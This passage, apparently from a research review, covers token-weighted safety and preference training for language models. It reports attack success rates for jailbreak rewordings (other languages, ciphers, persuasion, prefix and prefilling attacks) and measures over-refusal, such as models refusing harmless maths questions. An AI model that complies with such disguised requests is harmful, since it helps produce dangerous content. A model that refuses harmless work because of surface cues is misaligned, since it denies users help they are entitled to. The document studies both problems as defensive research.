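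Unlike W-DOOR's weights, these can differ a lot between tokens. If the teacher is certain, a token the student gives a probability of 0.05 gets 19 times the weight of one it gives 0.95. The difference is much smaller on average. When Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the tokens that matter for safety, those tokens had about 1.7 times the average weight of the others on Qwen3-8B and 1.6 times on Llama-3-8B.

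The training data covered English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests added six more. The table shows attack success rates averaged over all ten languages for the version that trains on the student's own responses.

| Model and test | Before training | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.1% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
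| Llama-3-8B, MultiJail | 21.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 15.8% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

In these four rows, the weights account for between 7% and 10% of the total improvement, a share similar to that for W-DOOR, and the multilingual training accounts for the rest. But the evidence that the weights have an effect is stronger here. Qin and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted training on four models and two tests, with responses drawn from either the student or the teacher, and the weighted version did better in all 16 comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 2.9 points and averaged about 1.5. The comparisons share models and data, so they aren't independent, but noise alone would rarely produce such consistent results.

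The refusals extended to languages outside the training data. In Swahili, for example, the attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 69.5% to 4.1% for Llama-3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 63.8% after training on the teacher's responses, mostly because Qin and colleagues count invalid replies as successful attacks. Only 6.7% of the replies were unsafe, and another 57.1% were invalid because the model writes Swahili badly.

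The information given to the teacher made a bigger difference than how the loss weighted its words. When Qin and colleagues gave the teacher ready-made refusals instead of the English request and the instruction to reason, Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail was 11.6%, compared with 2.0% for the full method. Its score on a multilingual knowledge test also fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. They suspect that the student learned a shortcut. The student seems to learn less from being given the right refusal than from being shown how to arrive at one.

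### Separate weights for reasons and answers

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu and colleagues suspected that models refuse without understanding why. They tested this by damaging the parts of a model that help it reason.

Hu and colleagues first trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. One set classified questions as harmful or harmless, and another classified answers to commonsense questions as correct or incorrect. The harmfulness classifiers were almost perfectly accurate from the earliest layers. The commonsense classifiers stayed near chance for the first 11 layers and rose above 60% only in later layers. The researchers then switched off the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose commonsense classifiers were most accurate.

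| Model | Commonsense accuracy, before and after | Safe replies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

The models kept refusing harmful questions even after damage that ruined their common sense. Hu and colleagues conclude that current safety alignment doesn't rest on reasoning. That seems right for blunt requests, but the harmful questions came from collections such as AdvBench, where the harm is usually obvious from the words and takes little reasoning to spot. A more telling experiment would test whether the damaged models still refuse disguised requests that they had refused before the damage. If they did, the conclusion would be much stronger.

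The remedy has two stages. The first fine-tunes a base model on 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones, each with a written explanation before the answer. For a harmful request, the explanation covers what is harmful about it and why the model should decline. This works well, but in about 15% of the remaining failures the explanation and the answer do not match, with sound reasoning before an unsafe answer or bad reasoning before a safe one. Standard DPO compares whole responses and can miss such a mismatch.

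Alignment-Weighted DPO therefore computes one DPO loss on the reasoning tokens and another on the answer tokens:

loss = w_reasoning × DPO loss(reasoning) + w_answer × DPO loss(answer)

For each prompt, the fine-tuned model writes five responses. A judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole response from 0 to 1, and pairs with sufficiently different overall scores become training data. Each part is weighted in proportion to the difference between the two responses' scores for it. If the preferred response scores 0.1 on both parts, and the rejected one scores 0.2 for its reasoning and 0.9 for its answer, the differences are 0.1 and 0.8, so the reasoning gets a weight of 0.11 and the answer 0.89. Within each part, all tokens count equally.

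These weights depend on the judge's scores, which are less reliable for reasoning than for answers. When Hu and colleagues rephrased the judge's instructions, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for reasoning. A different prompt for the judge could therefore noticeably change the weights for the same pair of responses. The formula as written also gives the reasoning a negative weight if the preferred response contains the worse reasoning.

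### Results on twenty rewordings

SORRY-Bench, the main test, rewrites harmful requests from 44 categories in 20 ways, including slang, persuasive framings, ciphers and other languages. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B at successive stages of training. The models in the last two columns were trained on the same preference data, so the difference between them isolates the effect of giving the two parts extra weight.

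| Kind of request | Base model | After safety examples with reasons | Standard DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 69.55% | 10.23% | 1.82% | 1.82% |
| Writing styles | 60.66% | 5.76% | 1.21% | 0.87% |
| Persuasion | 13.86% | 4.00% | 0.68% | 0.55% |
| Encodings | 0.28% | 6.02% | 4.32% | 0.11% |
| Other languages | 63.09% | 5.00% | 1.73% | 1.36% |
| Average | 39.02% | 5.42% | 1.83% | 0.81% |

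Hu and colleagues say that the weighted version consistently beats standard DPO. Its average attack success rate is less than half that of standard DPO, but nearly four fifths of that advantage comes from the encoded requests. Without them, the averages are about 1.2% for standard DPO and 1.0% for the weighted version. The results for standard DPO also vary so much between encodings that a single encoding probably caused most of the difference.

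The encoded requests are a poor test of safety. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to only 0.28% of them, presumably because it couldn't decode them, so a low rate for a trained model may just mean that it couldn't either. For the rewordings that did get harmful replies from the base model, nearly all the improvement came before the decisive parts of the refusal were given extra weight.

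The method also helped a model that already had safety training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rate of harmful output fell from 7.2% to 2.9%, and its rate in other languages fell from 21.4% to 9.1%. General reasoning ability was not enough to prevent harmful output. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model that does well on reasoning benchmarks, gave harmful output for 47.2% of the requests.

Hu and colleagues also tested what they call a prefix attack, which adds a marker to the prompt to make the model skip its reasoning. The average attack success rate on their Llama-3.2-3B model rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%. This is good for safety, but it seems at odds with their account. If the trained model refuses just as well without writing any reasons, its refusals don't depend on working through them at the time. Training on explanations may have improved how the model reads requests, which would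 be useful in itself. The attack also supplies no harmful text, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on the usual prefilling test.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions used here to measure ordinary ability, the weighted version scored 58.3% and standard DPO 57.7%. Exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so a model could score well on them and still refuse far too often on other prompts.

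### Training on the refusal alone

W-DOOR gives more weight to typical refusal words, and Alignment-Weighted DPO to whichever part of the response went wrong. A cruder method is to train on only one part of the response and delete the rest. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each of 256 refusals into a stock statement, such as an apology for not being able to help, and the reasons that followed. They then trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples plus the statements alone, the reasons alone, or both.

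The table shows the share of requests the models complied with. The harmless requests only sound dangerous, and the harmful ones come from four benchmarks that include disguised requests.

| Model | Trained on | Harmless requests (higher is better) | Harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 46% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons only | 65% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 40% | 21% |
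| Mistral-7B | Statement only | 55% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | Reasons only | 76% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 52% | 16% |

Models trained on the statement alone did worse in both columns than models trained on the reasons alone, refusing more harmless requests and complying with more harmful ones. On blunt harmful requests, all three kinds of training worked well, with compliance between 0% and 6%, so a test with only those requests would have missed this weakness. The reasons-only models did slightly worse than the others on one of the two sets of blunt requests, complying with 6%.

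This is the best evidence so far that concentrating the training signal on a few stock words can make refusals fragile against new wordings. It isn't conclusive, because removing the reasons also removed information that the statement-only models could have used to learn what was wrong with a request. The reasons helped most when they named the problem. Llama complied with 75% of harmless requests after training on reasons that mentioned the requested act, compared with 63% when the reasons referred only to "such a request".

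Adding a statement to the reasons also hurt, even though it removed no information. Llama complied with 40% of the harmless requests when the statement came at the start, compared with 55% or 56% when it came in the middle or at the end. When Kim and Kim replaced the apology with a cheerful "Thank you for asking!" in front of every set of reasons, compliance was still only 45%. Any fixed opening seems to make it easy for the model to sort requests by their surface features and then follow a set pattern.

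They tested this with five risky-sounding words, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each run, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training responses whose request contained one of the words. The resulting model's compliance with harmless requests containing that word was 6 to 24 points lower than that of a model trained only on reasons. The largest drop, for "money", is partly misleading, because compliance on those requests fell by 18 points whichever word they chose. For the other four words, the effect was specific to the chosen word, as one would expect if the model had associated the stock refusal with it.

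### Refusal triggers

If models learn to refuse in response to certain cues, they should also refuse harmless requests that contain the same cues. To make such requests, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful request in the training data and keep everything else, including the setting, the objects and the polite phrasing. They call what remains a refusal trigger, and they kept a trigger only if GPT-4o did not refuse it.

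They then wrote three rephrasings of each trigger, all harmless. The mildest uses different words for the same content, the next may drop one detail, and the last may drop several. The table gives the share that models refused before and after safety training in which refusals made up 20% of the loss. The Llama-3 model lacked its original safeguards and was trained on plain refusals. The Llama-2 model was the chat version and received a form of recovery training, in which a short agreeing phrase comes before the refusal.

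| Request | Llama-3, before | Llama-3, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The models were responding to the content around the harm, such as the objects and actions in the request. They refused less often as that content disappeared, but paraphrasing hardly changed the refusal rate, so they weren't matching exact words. The internal states of the recovery-trained Llama-2 also support this. In those states, the harmless requests it refused from an unrelated set of conversations were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

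Over-refusal and failure on reworded requests may therefore have a common cause. A model that relies on the cues surrounding a harmful request will refuse a harmless request with the same cues, and it may well answer a harmful one that lacks them. Xue and colleagues' step-by-step test covers only the harmless requests. The prediction about harmful requests is an inference, though the results on disguised requests make it plausible. Recovery training doesn't fix the problem, because it changes when the model refuses but not which cues it relies on.

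The usual precaution against over-refusal is to mix ordinary instructions into the training data, but it failed in these experiments. Llama-3 refused 95.8% of grade-school mathematics questions even with about 22,000 Alpaca examples in the mix. When Xue and colleagues replaced the Alpaca data with 248 triggers, each paired with a helpful answer, that rate dropped to 1.0%. On OR-Bench's hard set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, which is still very high. But the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench's unaltered requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

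The recovery-trained Llama-2 showed a similar exchange.

| Measure | Before training | With Alpaca data | With trigger data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses mathematics questions | 0.2% | 51.2% | 1.0% |
| Refuses OR-Bench's hard set | 4.9% | 99.9% | 55.3% |
| Supplied openings succeed, HEx-PHI | 62.4% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Supplied openings succeed, SORRY-Bench | 47.6% | 18.2% | 25.1% |

Most of the protection against supplied openings remained after the data changed. The over-refusal with Alpaca is much worse than anything Qi and colleagues or Zhang, Estornell and colleagues saw after recovery training, so it probably depends on details of the training recipe. Both rates are also measured by looking for typical refusal phrases. An evasive reply without such a phrase counts as a successful attack, and a model like Kim and Kim's, which gives reasons but never says that it refuses, would look dangerous.

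The harmless examples had to closely resemble the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues built them from the rephrased triggers that drop one detail, Llama-3's refusal rate on everyday conversations rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Putting more weight on the words of a refusal cannot teach the model to tell the two apart, because the same cues always lead to a refusal in the refusal data.

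## Token-weighted preference optimization for general quality

W-DOOR and Alignment-Weighted DPO put extra weight on parts of a refusal. Most research on token-weighted DPO has a broader aim, which is to make a model's answers more helpful or accurate. Because ordinary DPO weights all the tokens in a response equally, it also pushes up filler in good answers and pushes down correct statements in bad ones. The weighted variants change the loss to

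loss = −log σ(β × [Σ wₜ⁺dₜ⁺ − Σ wₜ⁻dₜ⁻])

Here dₜ is again a token's gain in log-probability, this time over the reference model. With every weight at 1, this is plain DPO.

### Limiting drift without choosing tokens

Despite its name, token-level DPO, or TDPO, doesn't weight tokens differently. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that during DPO a model drifts away from its reference faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones. They add up the per-token KL divergence along each response, this time as KL(P_ref ‖ P), and call the sum K(y). Their loss is

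loss = −log σ(β × [R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)] − αβ × [K(y⁻) − K(y⁺)])

In the better of TDPO's two versions, K(y⁺) is a fixed baseline that contributes no gradient. The extra term therefore discourages drift along the rejected response, equally at every position. TDPO thus limits how far the model moves without selecting which tokens to learn from.

With Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023, TDPO raised accuracy on a set of dialogues from 59.4% to 67.3% and made the responses more varied. Later groups could not reproduce much of an advantage. *TGDPO* (2025) found that TDPO performed very close to plain DPO on three common benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that TDPO did much worse than DPO, but they took DPO's settings from an earlier tuning search and had no such search for TDPO.

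For refusals, this constraint might even be counterproductive, because it would keep the model close to its reference on harmful answers, where the model has to differ from the reference to refuse robustly.

### Weights that fall with position

The simplest way to choose weights uses only a token's position. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, observed that DPO changes a model's predictions most at early positions, and that models are already quite confident about later tokens. They infer that the early tokens have the most room for improvement. Their method, D²PO, sets

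wₜ = γᵗ

counting from t = 0. Their best value, γ = 0.98, halves the weight about every 34 tokens. In a 300-token response, the first 50 tokens then carry 64% of the total weight, compared with 17% under equal weights.

Suppose someone asks how many legs a spider has. The preferred response is "Sure! Eight legs." and the rejected one is "Well, six legs." The table uses γ = 0.8 because γ = 0.98 would barely change the weights over five tokens; 0.8 shrinks the weight as much in one token as 0.98 does in eleven. The number after each token is its assumed probability p before training. By the 1 − p rule, each token gets a push equal to its weight times 1 − p. The table shows each token's share of the total push in the pair.

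| Preferred token | Equal weights | Decay | Rejected token | Equal weights | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (0.2) | 23.5% | 28.8% | Well (0.1) | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| ! (0.8) | 5.9% | 5.8% | , (0.9) | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Eight (0.6) | 11.8% | 9.2% | six (0.3) | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| legs (0.95) | 1.5% | 0.9% | legs (0.95) | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| . (0.9) | 2.9% | 1.5% | . (0.9) | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The only factual difference between the answers is the number. With equal weights, the two number words get 32% of the update, and the two opening words, which differ only in tone, get 50%. Position decay changes these shares to 25% and 61%, so in this pair it moves signal from the decisive token towards tone. It would help in a pair where the opening words committed the model to a good or a bad answer.

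The result would be different if both responses began with the same words. DPO would raise the probability of those words in one response and lower it by the same amount in the other, so the two effects would cancel. They also cancel under position decay, because tokens at the same position have the same weight. They may not cancel when the weights depend on which response a token belongs to.

### Weights that depend on content

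TIS-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimates a token's importance by comparing two models. One of them, P⁺, leans towards preferred responses, and the other, P⁻, leans towards rejected ones. The weight is

wₜ = exp(μ × clamp(log [P⁺(yₜ) / P⁻(yₜ)], −0.5, 1.5))

where μ is 1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, and the clamp cuts off values outside the range. A token in the preferred response counts for more if P⁺ favors it, and a token in the rejected response counts for more if P⁻ does. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of making the two models: giving one model opposite instructions, fine-tuning separate copies on preferred and rejected responses, and running DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped. The last worked best. TIS-DPO also keeps a weighted form of TDPO's KL term, but removing it made little difference.

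Attention weighting needs no extra models. Huang and colleagues scale the attention aₜ that each token receives while the model judges the pair, so that the values in a response add up to 1. The weight in the loss is then

wₜ = n × aₜ

for a response of n tokens, so the average weight is 1. Many of the heaviest tokens are verdict words such as "Yes", "No" and "False", or parts of negations such as "doesn't". Models also tend to attend strongly to the first token whatever it is, so Huang and colleagues reset its weight to the average.

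Removing that correction put a very heavy weight on the first token but made little difference to general quality. The first token then carried about 8% of the total weight on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, roughly 29 times an equal share. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 61.1% without the correction and 60.8% with it, while results on the other measures were slightly worse without it.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, reweight only the rejected response. They start from the observation that a rejected answer often contains correct calculations or sensible formatting, and that pushing these down may also damage the preferred behavior. For each rejected token, they compute the gradient gₜ that would make the token more likely. They then compare it with the gradient for the preferred response in the same pair, g_pair, and with the average gradient over all preferred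 responses, g_all:

sₜ = max(gₜ · g_pair, gₜ · g_all)

wₜ = σ(−sₜ / largest |s| in the response)

A high sₜ means that raising the rejected token's probability would also help preferred responses, so the method penalizes the token less. In one rejected answer about chemistry, the word "acid" got a low weight where it described an oxide correctly and a high weight where it described one wrongly. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but the same weights can be reused for many runs.

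Because the rejected tokens weigh less than the preferred ones, the updates to words that both responses share no longer cancel. The net update raises these words' probability, as if the method had mixed in some SFT on the preferred response. Other researchers had already added an SFT term to DPO to stop preferred responses from becoming less likely during training.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, address a different problem, which is that people often label preference pairs wrongly. Their method ranks every token in a training batch by the probability the model gives it. Let F be a token's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. Both tokens at position t then get the weight

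wₜ = 1.5 × exp(−0.3 × (Fₜ⁻ − Fₜ⁺))

If the model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one, the label may be wrong, so the weight drops. Zhu and colleagues derive an ideal weight that depends on the chance of a wrong label and the size of the gradient, and use the rank difference as a substitute that is easier to compute. The rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the ideal weight, so it captures only about a fifth of the variation. It also compares tokens that share a position, such as the tenth token of each answer, even though they may be unrelated.

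The formulas allow very different amounts of concentration.

| Method | Basis for the weights | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| TDPO | None | Always 1 |
| D²PO | Position | 1 for the first token, 0.13 for the 101st, 0.02 for the 201st |
| TIS-DPO | Contrast between two models | 0.61 to 4.48 if preferred, 0.22 to 1.65 if rejected |
| Attention weighting | The model's attention as judge | Heaviest token about 33 times the average |
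| GAW-PO | Agreement between gradients | 1 if preferred, 0.27 to 0.73 if rejected |
| PORT | Rank of token probabilities | 1.11 to 2.02 |

The two newest methods, GAW-PO and PORT, vary token weights less than the other methods that vary them. Within a response, the largest possible weight is less than three times the smallest.

### Gains over plain DPO

The table compares each method with plain DPO and with the best other method in the same study. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates. The rows come from different test set-ups, so figures are comparable only within a row.

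| Method | Model | Measure | DPO | Weighted | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Llama-2-7B | Safe replies | 74.4% | 96.7% | 79.8% (KTO) |
| D²PO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 47.6% | 53.5% | 50.3% (SimPO) |
| D²PO | Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 53.4% | 59.7% | 58.4% (SimPO) |
| D²PO | Mistral-NeMo-12B | AlpacaEval | 53.3% | 62.1% | 55.0% (SimPO) |
| Attention weighting | Llama-3-8B after SFT | AlpacaEval | 22.9% | 21.6% | 32.3% (SimPO) |
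| Attention weighting | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 49.0% | 60.8% | 56.8% (SimPO) |
| GAW-PO | OLMo-3-7B | Average of 11 benchmarks | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.3 (TIS-DPO) |
| PORT | Llama-2-7B | Win rate, 30% of labels flipped | 56.8% | 67.6% | 64.8% (SamS) |
| PORT | Qwen3-4B | Win rate, 30% of labels flipped | 46.3% | 53.6% | 53.8% (SamS) |

KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and SamS selects which samples to train on. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. None of these methods gives more weight to important tokens.

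People preferred D²PO's answers too. In blind comparisons with DPO on Gemma-2-9B, four evaluators gave D²PO 116 wins, 36 ties and 48 losses on AlpacaEval prompts, and 107 wins, 62 ties and 31 losses on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts. D²PO also preserved general knowledge better than DPO. Llama-3's MMLU score was 61.7% before training, 61.4% after D²PO and 56.7% after DPO.

It's less clear that the gains come from favoring early tokens. DPO tends to make responses longer, and D²PO counteracts this by giving almost no weight to the extra tokens at the end of a long response. SimPO also corrects for length, but it weights all tokens within a response equally. It achieved most of the improvement on Gemma but much less on Mistral, so length is probably only part of the explanation.

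The comparison with DPO also has a problem of scale. Shao and colleagues used β = 0.1 for both methods to keep the comparison fair, but D²PO's weights add up to at most 50, while DPO's add up to 300 for a 300-token response. The same change in each token's probability therefore changes D²PO's loss much less, and the model can drift further before the training signal fades. Plain DPO with a smaller β would have been a useful control.

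Two of their other experiments add a little more evidence. Values of γ slightly above 1, which favor later tokens, did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. With full weight on the head of the response and none on the rest, Gemma scored 54.7% on AlpacaEval, about the same as with DPO. A gentle decay works better than this sharp cutoff, so the later tokens seem to contribute something.

GAW-PO has the best controls, though not in its main comparison, where Dutulescu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate five times DPO's. The one-point gain in that comparison therefore can't be attributed to the token weights alone. In a second experiment, they used the same learning rate for both methods and varied β. DPO did best at around β = 0.02 and collapsed at much smaller values. GAW-PO kept improving down to β = 0.002, where it averaged 47.8, better than DPO at any β.

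They then repeated that run with other weights on the rejected tokens. The model scored 45.7 when every rejected token had the same weight of 0.489, the average under GAW-PO, and 44.5 when the weights were random between 0 and 1. It had started at 39.9, so equal weights produced about three quarters of GAW-PO's improvement. More than half of the remaining 2.1 points came from one programming benchmark, HumanEval+, where the model scored 75.4% with GAW-PO's weights and 62.4% with equal ones. Choosing the right tokens seems to matter mostly when a wrong answer shares a lot of correct content with a right one, as wrong programs often do.

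Liu and colleagues ran a similar control for TIS-DPO and found a much larger effect. The share of safe replies was 96.7% with estimated weights, 74.9% with equal weights and 21% with random ones. But they drew the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter would be negative and push tokens in the wrong direction, which may explain much of the drop. The large gap between estimated and equal weights is more informative. It may be specific to safety, though, since TIS-DPO beat DPO by only 0.3 points on the general benchmarks that Dutulescu and colleagues used.

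PORT's advantage over DPO grew as the labels got worse. With 20% of labels flipped in a set of safety dialogues, 56% of replies were safe with PORT and 45% with DPO. With 40% flipped, 53% were safe with PORT and 38% with DPO. However, PORT's token weights are too mild to do much to suppress a corrupted token. They average around 1.5, which has roughly the same effect as raising β by half and could by itself make a model slower to memorize wrong labels. Testing DPO with every weight fixed at 1.5 would separate the effect of larger weights overall from the effect of weighting tokens differently.

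### Preference data whose first half is enough

In all these methods, a designer decides where the signal goes. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that measured refusals, studied where the signal already lies in the data. They cut both responses in every preference pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens, then trained on the shortened responses, weighting all tokens equally as usual.

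They trained reward models from Gemma-2B on four datasets and evaluated the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork data and measured its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate, which was 21.5% before DPO.

| Training | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
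|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| Reward model, RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| Reward model, SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO, Skywork | 24.9% | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 21.1% |

Cutting the responses in half barely reduced performance. The same was true on SHP, where people wrote the responses, so the result isn't limited to text from language models. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, accuracy was 88% with full responses and 70.5% with only the first tenth of each response. Guessing would give 50%.

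The overall scores hide some large shifts within categories. When Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut the Skywork responses to the first 40%, accuracy on chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The improvement with RLHFlow also came almost entirely from reasoning. The second half of a solution probably contains something useful about reasoning, so the reward model may have learned a misleading pattern from the full responses that it did not learn from the shorter ones.

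These results are mainly about the data, since the method was the same throughout and the model learned about as much from half of each response as from the whole. This is probably because the quality of a response is fairly consistent. A careless answer is usually careless from the start, so its beginning is enough to predict the label, even if the worst mistake comes at the end. Length may also contribute, because cutting both responses by the same percentage leaves the longer one longer, and a model could still learn to prefer length.

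"Shallow" means something much weaker here than it does for refusals. Half of a 300-token answer is 150 tokens, whereas a refusal can depend on its first five. When Qi, Qiu and colleagues kept only the first quarter of each answer, DPO brought no improvement. This result doesn't support putting nearly all the weight on a few opening words, and neither does the poor result of D²PO's sharp cutoff.

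### What win rates leave untested

Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on shortened data is itself shallow alignment, which improves scores but may move a model further from what people value. One of their experiments shows why this problem would not show up in the scores. They had a DPO-trained model write the first part of each response and its reference model, which lacked the DPO training, write the rest, so the change was confined to the opening. For the same total divergence from the reference model, this combination earned a higher reward score than blending the two models at every token.

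None of the main experiments on these six methods includes a prefilling, rewording or retraining test. The experiments on D²PO and attention weighting report win rates and judges' scores, and those on D²PO also report benchmark scores. The GAW-PO experiments report only benchmark scores. TDPO's experiments add measures of accuracy, variety and divergence. Those on TIS-DPO and PORT also report safety rates, but only for replies that the model started itself. Such results can show that a method improves ordinary answers, but not whether the improvement is deep. The truncation study also lacks prefilling, rewording and retraining tests.

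Researchers could easily run a prefilling test for general quality by supplying the first fifty tokens of a rejected answer and comparing how well the DPO model and the weighted model continue it. D²PO would be the most interesting case because it gives almost no weight to the later part of a long response. A model trained this way might recover poorly from a bad start, or learning to write better openings might also have improved its later text, since the same parameters produce both.

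## Credit assignment in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually assigns a single number, the reward, to a finished response. The reward comes from a reward model in training from human feedback, and from a program that checks whether the final answer is correct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens in the response contributed to the reward. Responses range from about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026).

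GRPO, a common RLVR method, samples a group of responses to each problem and gives every token in a response the same weight, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, every token in those two gets a weight of 1.73, and every token in the other six gets −0.58. Training can therefore reinforce a pointless detour in a correct response or discourage a good idea in a wrong one. Over many samples, the updates from tokens that make no difference to the reward cancel out, as in Young's analysis of harm information, but they add noise in the meantime.

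### Splitting a reward of 1

Two methods from 2024 use the reward model itself to divide the reward. In attention-based credit, which Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced, each token's share is proportional to the attention it gets in the reward model's last layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead score every partial response and credit each token with the change it causes:

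share of token t = r(x, y₁ … yₜ) − r(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks a model whether a whale is a fish, and it answers "No, it isn't." The table splits a reward of 1 across the answer's five tokens, using invented attention weights and scores. The reward model's score is 0 for the question alone, then 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 after each successive token.

| Method | No | , | it | isn't | . | Total |
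|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention-based credit | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1 |
| RED | 0.70 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |

RED can penalize one token in a good response, whereas attention-based credit divides the final reward among all the tokens, so each token's share has the same sign as that reward.

Splitting a reward across tokens leaves the best policy unchanged if the shares add up to the original reward for every response and training doesn't discount later rewards. Each response then earns the same total as before, so the ranking of responses stays the same. RED's shares add up to the final score minus the score for the prompt alone. Subtracting the prompt's score doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for all responses to that prompt. A bonus of 0.1 for every "therefore" would change the totals, and the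 model could earn more by repeating the word.

In their simplest version, Chan and colleagues add the shares to the original reward, which doubles the total. This doesn't change the best policy if there is no KL penalty, but if there is one, it halves the penalty's relative strength. They often use a weighted average of the two rewards instead, which keeps the total constant.

RED also leaves the average gradient unchanged if training credits each token with all the reward from that token onward. In the example, "isn't" gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is the final score of 1 minus the 0.6 that the reward model gave to "No, it". The subtracted score depends only on earlier text, so it is the same whichever token comes next. RED can therefore reduce noise in the signal, but on average it doesn't move signal toward decisive tokens. In practice, the average gradient is only approximately unchanged,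 because algorithms such as PPO estimate these sums with a learned value function.

Chan and colleagues report that attention-based credit made training faster and more stable, and sometimes led to a better final model. But when Li and colleagues compared it with RED on question answering, RED did better than ordinary PPO with all three base models, while attention-based credit did worse than PPO. They suspect that attention doesn't show what drove the reward model's score. A weakness of RED is that it relies on scores for unfinished responses from a model that learned to judge finished ones. The guarantee about the best policy applies to both methods, so it is evidently of little use for predicting the results of limited training.

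### Training on the most uncertain fifth

Other methods keep the same reward for the whole response but train on only some of its tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, select tokens by entropy. They first had Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning. Entropy was below 0.01 at more than half of the positions and above 0.672 at a fifth. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where an argument can change direction. Those with the lowest entropy mostly completed words, code or formulas.

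They then trained three base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, once on all tokens and once on only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each batch. The table gives accuracy with all tokens, then with the selected fifth. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
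| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% |

Training on the other 80% of tokens did much worse. This is better evidence that the uncertain tokens matter than the success of the selected fifth, because even a random fifth might be enough. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) proves that training on random tokens gives the same average gradient as training on all of them, if each selected token gets a correspondingly larger weight. With a random fifth, individual gradients would typically be about 2.2 times as large and much noisier.

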